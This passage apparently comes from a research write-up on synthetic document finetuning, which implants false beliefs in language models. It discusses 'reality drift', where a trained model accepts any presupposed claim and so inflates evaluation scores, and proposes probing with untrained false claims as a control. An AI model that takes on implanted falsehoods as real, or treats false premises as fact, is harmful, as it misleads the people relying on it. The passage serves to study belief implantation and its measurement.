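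Reality drift could inflate scores on questions about consequences, because a model that has become more willing to treat invented things as real may accept whatever a question presupposes, including an implanted claim it hasn't absorbed. Asking the trained model about the consequences of other false claims, which its documents never mentioned, would help check for this. In Sutradhar and Roger's internal readings, ordinary SDF models still registered other false facts as false and accepted only the one they had been trained on, which offers some reassurance.
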